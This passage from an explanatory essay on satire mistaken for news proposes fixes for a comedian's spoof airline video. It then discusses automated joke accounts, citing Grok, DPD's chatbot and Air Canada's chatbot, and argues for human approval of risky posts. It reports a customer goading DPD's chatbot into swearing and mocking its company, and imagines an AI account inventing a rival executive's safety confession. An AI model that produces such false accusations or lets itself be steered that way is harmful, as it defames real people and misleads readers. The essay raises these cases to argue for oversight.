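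Correcting the original is usually better than deleting it. Deletion leaves the unlabelled copies in circulation and removes the version that would show fact-checkers where those copies came from. An exception would be a joke that is causing immediate harm, for instance by sending passengers to the wrong airport.

| Repair | Without the caption | Still | Five-second clip | Cost to the joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
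| Impossible premise | Clear | Clear if the impossible part is visible | Clear if the impossible part is visible | Loses much of the criticism |
| Invented airline | Believable, but about nobody real | The same | The same | Loses the specific target |
| Notice inside the frame | Clear | Clear unless cropped | Clear unless cropped | Spoils some of the surprise |
| Later release | Slightly less believable | The same | The same | Less topical |
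| Prepared correction | Helps people who look for it | The same | The same | Explains the joke, but only if needed |

Combining the notice with the prepared correction is the most worthwhile option, because it protects people who see only a fragment and requires no changes to the script. If the comedian refuses a notice, she should at least move the auction of the sunset to the first few seconds and show a sale sign behind the speaker.

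### A company's own joke-writing chatbot

The comedian can spend an afternoon testing one video, but a company that lets software write and post jokes may publish hundreds before anybody reads them. Suppose the airline's marketing department responds to her video with an AI-run account that makes fun of the day's news and is labeled as automated in its profile. One morning the account jokes that the head of a rival airline has admitted to skipping safety checks, and a passenger shares a screenshot.

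Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that because Grok is built into X, people can post its output publicly, where it can go viral. An operator can change what its bot does. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that, after widespread criticism in January 2026, xAI introduced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. The incident was not about satire, but a company that can block such pictures can also stop an account from inventing confessions.

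A private chat can become public too. In January 2024 a customer of the delivery company DPD got its chatbot to swear and write a poem calling the company useless, then posted the conversation. DPD switched off the AI part of the service. Readers enjoyed the joke because DPD was the target. If the poem had accused a named courier of theft, a screenshot that left out the customer's request might have looked like an accusation from the company.

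A human should approve a joke before publication if it names or imitates a real person, attributes words to anybody, or accuses someone of wrongdoing. Jokes about elections, deaths, court cases and emergencies also need approval, even if they name nobody, because readers are looking for real news about these subjects. The software can probably publish puns about a company's own products, such as an airline's sandwiches, without approval.

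Having an editor check only the jokes that mention real people or sensitive events keeps the work manageable. If the account writes 200 jokes a day and each takes a minute to check, checking them all takes three hours and 20 minutes. If 30 of them mention real people or sensitive events, checking those takes half an hour. With no checks, even if only one joke in 500 contained a damaging false claim, the account would publish one every two and a half days on average.

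The editor should know which real event a joke is based on, check that fact, and consider whether a stranger who saw only a screenshot could believe the invented part. The editor also needs the authority to reject jokes and stop the account, and enough time to review each post, which someone approving 200 posts in ten minutes doesn't have. A good editor will improve the comedy as well, since even The Onion's writers discard most of their headlines.

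Anthropic requires a qualified person to review AI recommendations in areas such as medicine, law and employment. Comedy is not one of those areas, so a company using Claude to write jokes has to set its own rule for approving them. Anthropic also makes users responsible for the agents they deploy, and requires public-facing chatbots to tell people they are talking to AI. Readers who see that notice would know that AI wrote the joke about the rival airline, but they could still think the airline's boss had made the admission.

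A company that runs an automated account should be responsible for what the account posts. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement discounts. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case didn't involve humour, and it doesn't settle how courts elsewhere would treat an automated joke. But the same reasoning applies to automated satire, because the company chooses to run the chatbot, benefits from it and can switch it off.

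An outside agency or model developer may share the blame, and the airline can try to recover its costs from them under a contract. But the rival's chief executive should not have to work out which supplier produced the sentence before getting a correction. The airline needs a named person who can remove the post, publish the correction from the same account and pause the feed while someone finds out why it generated the false admission.
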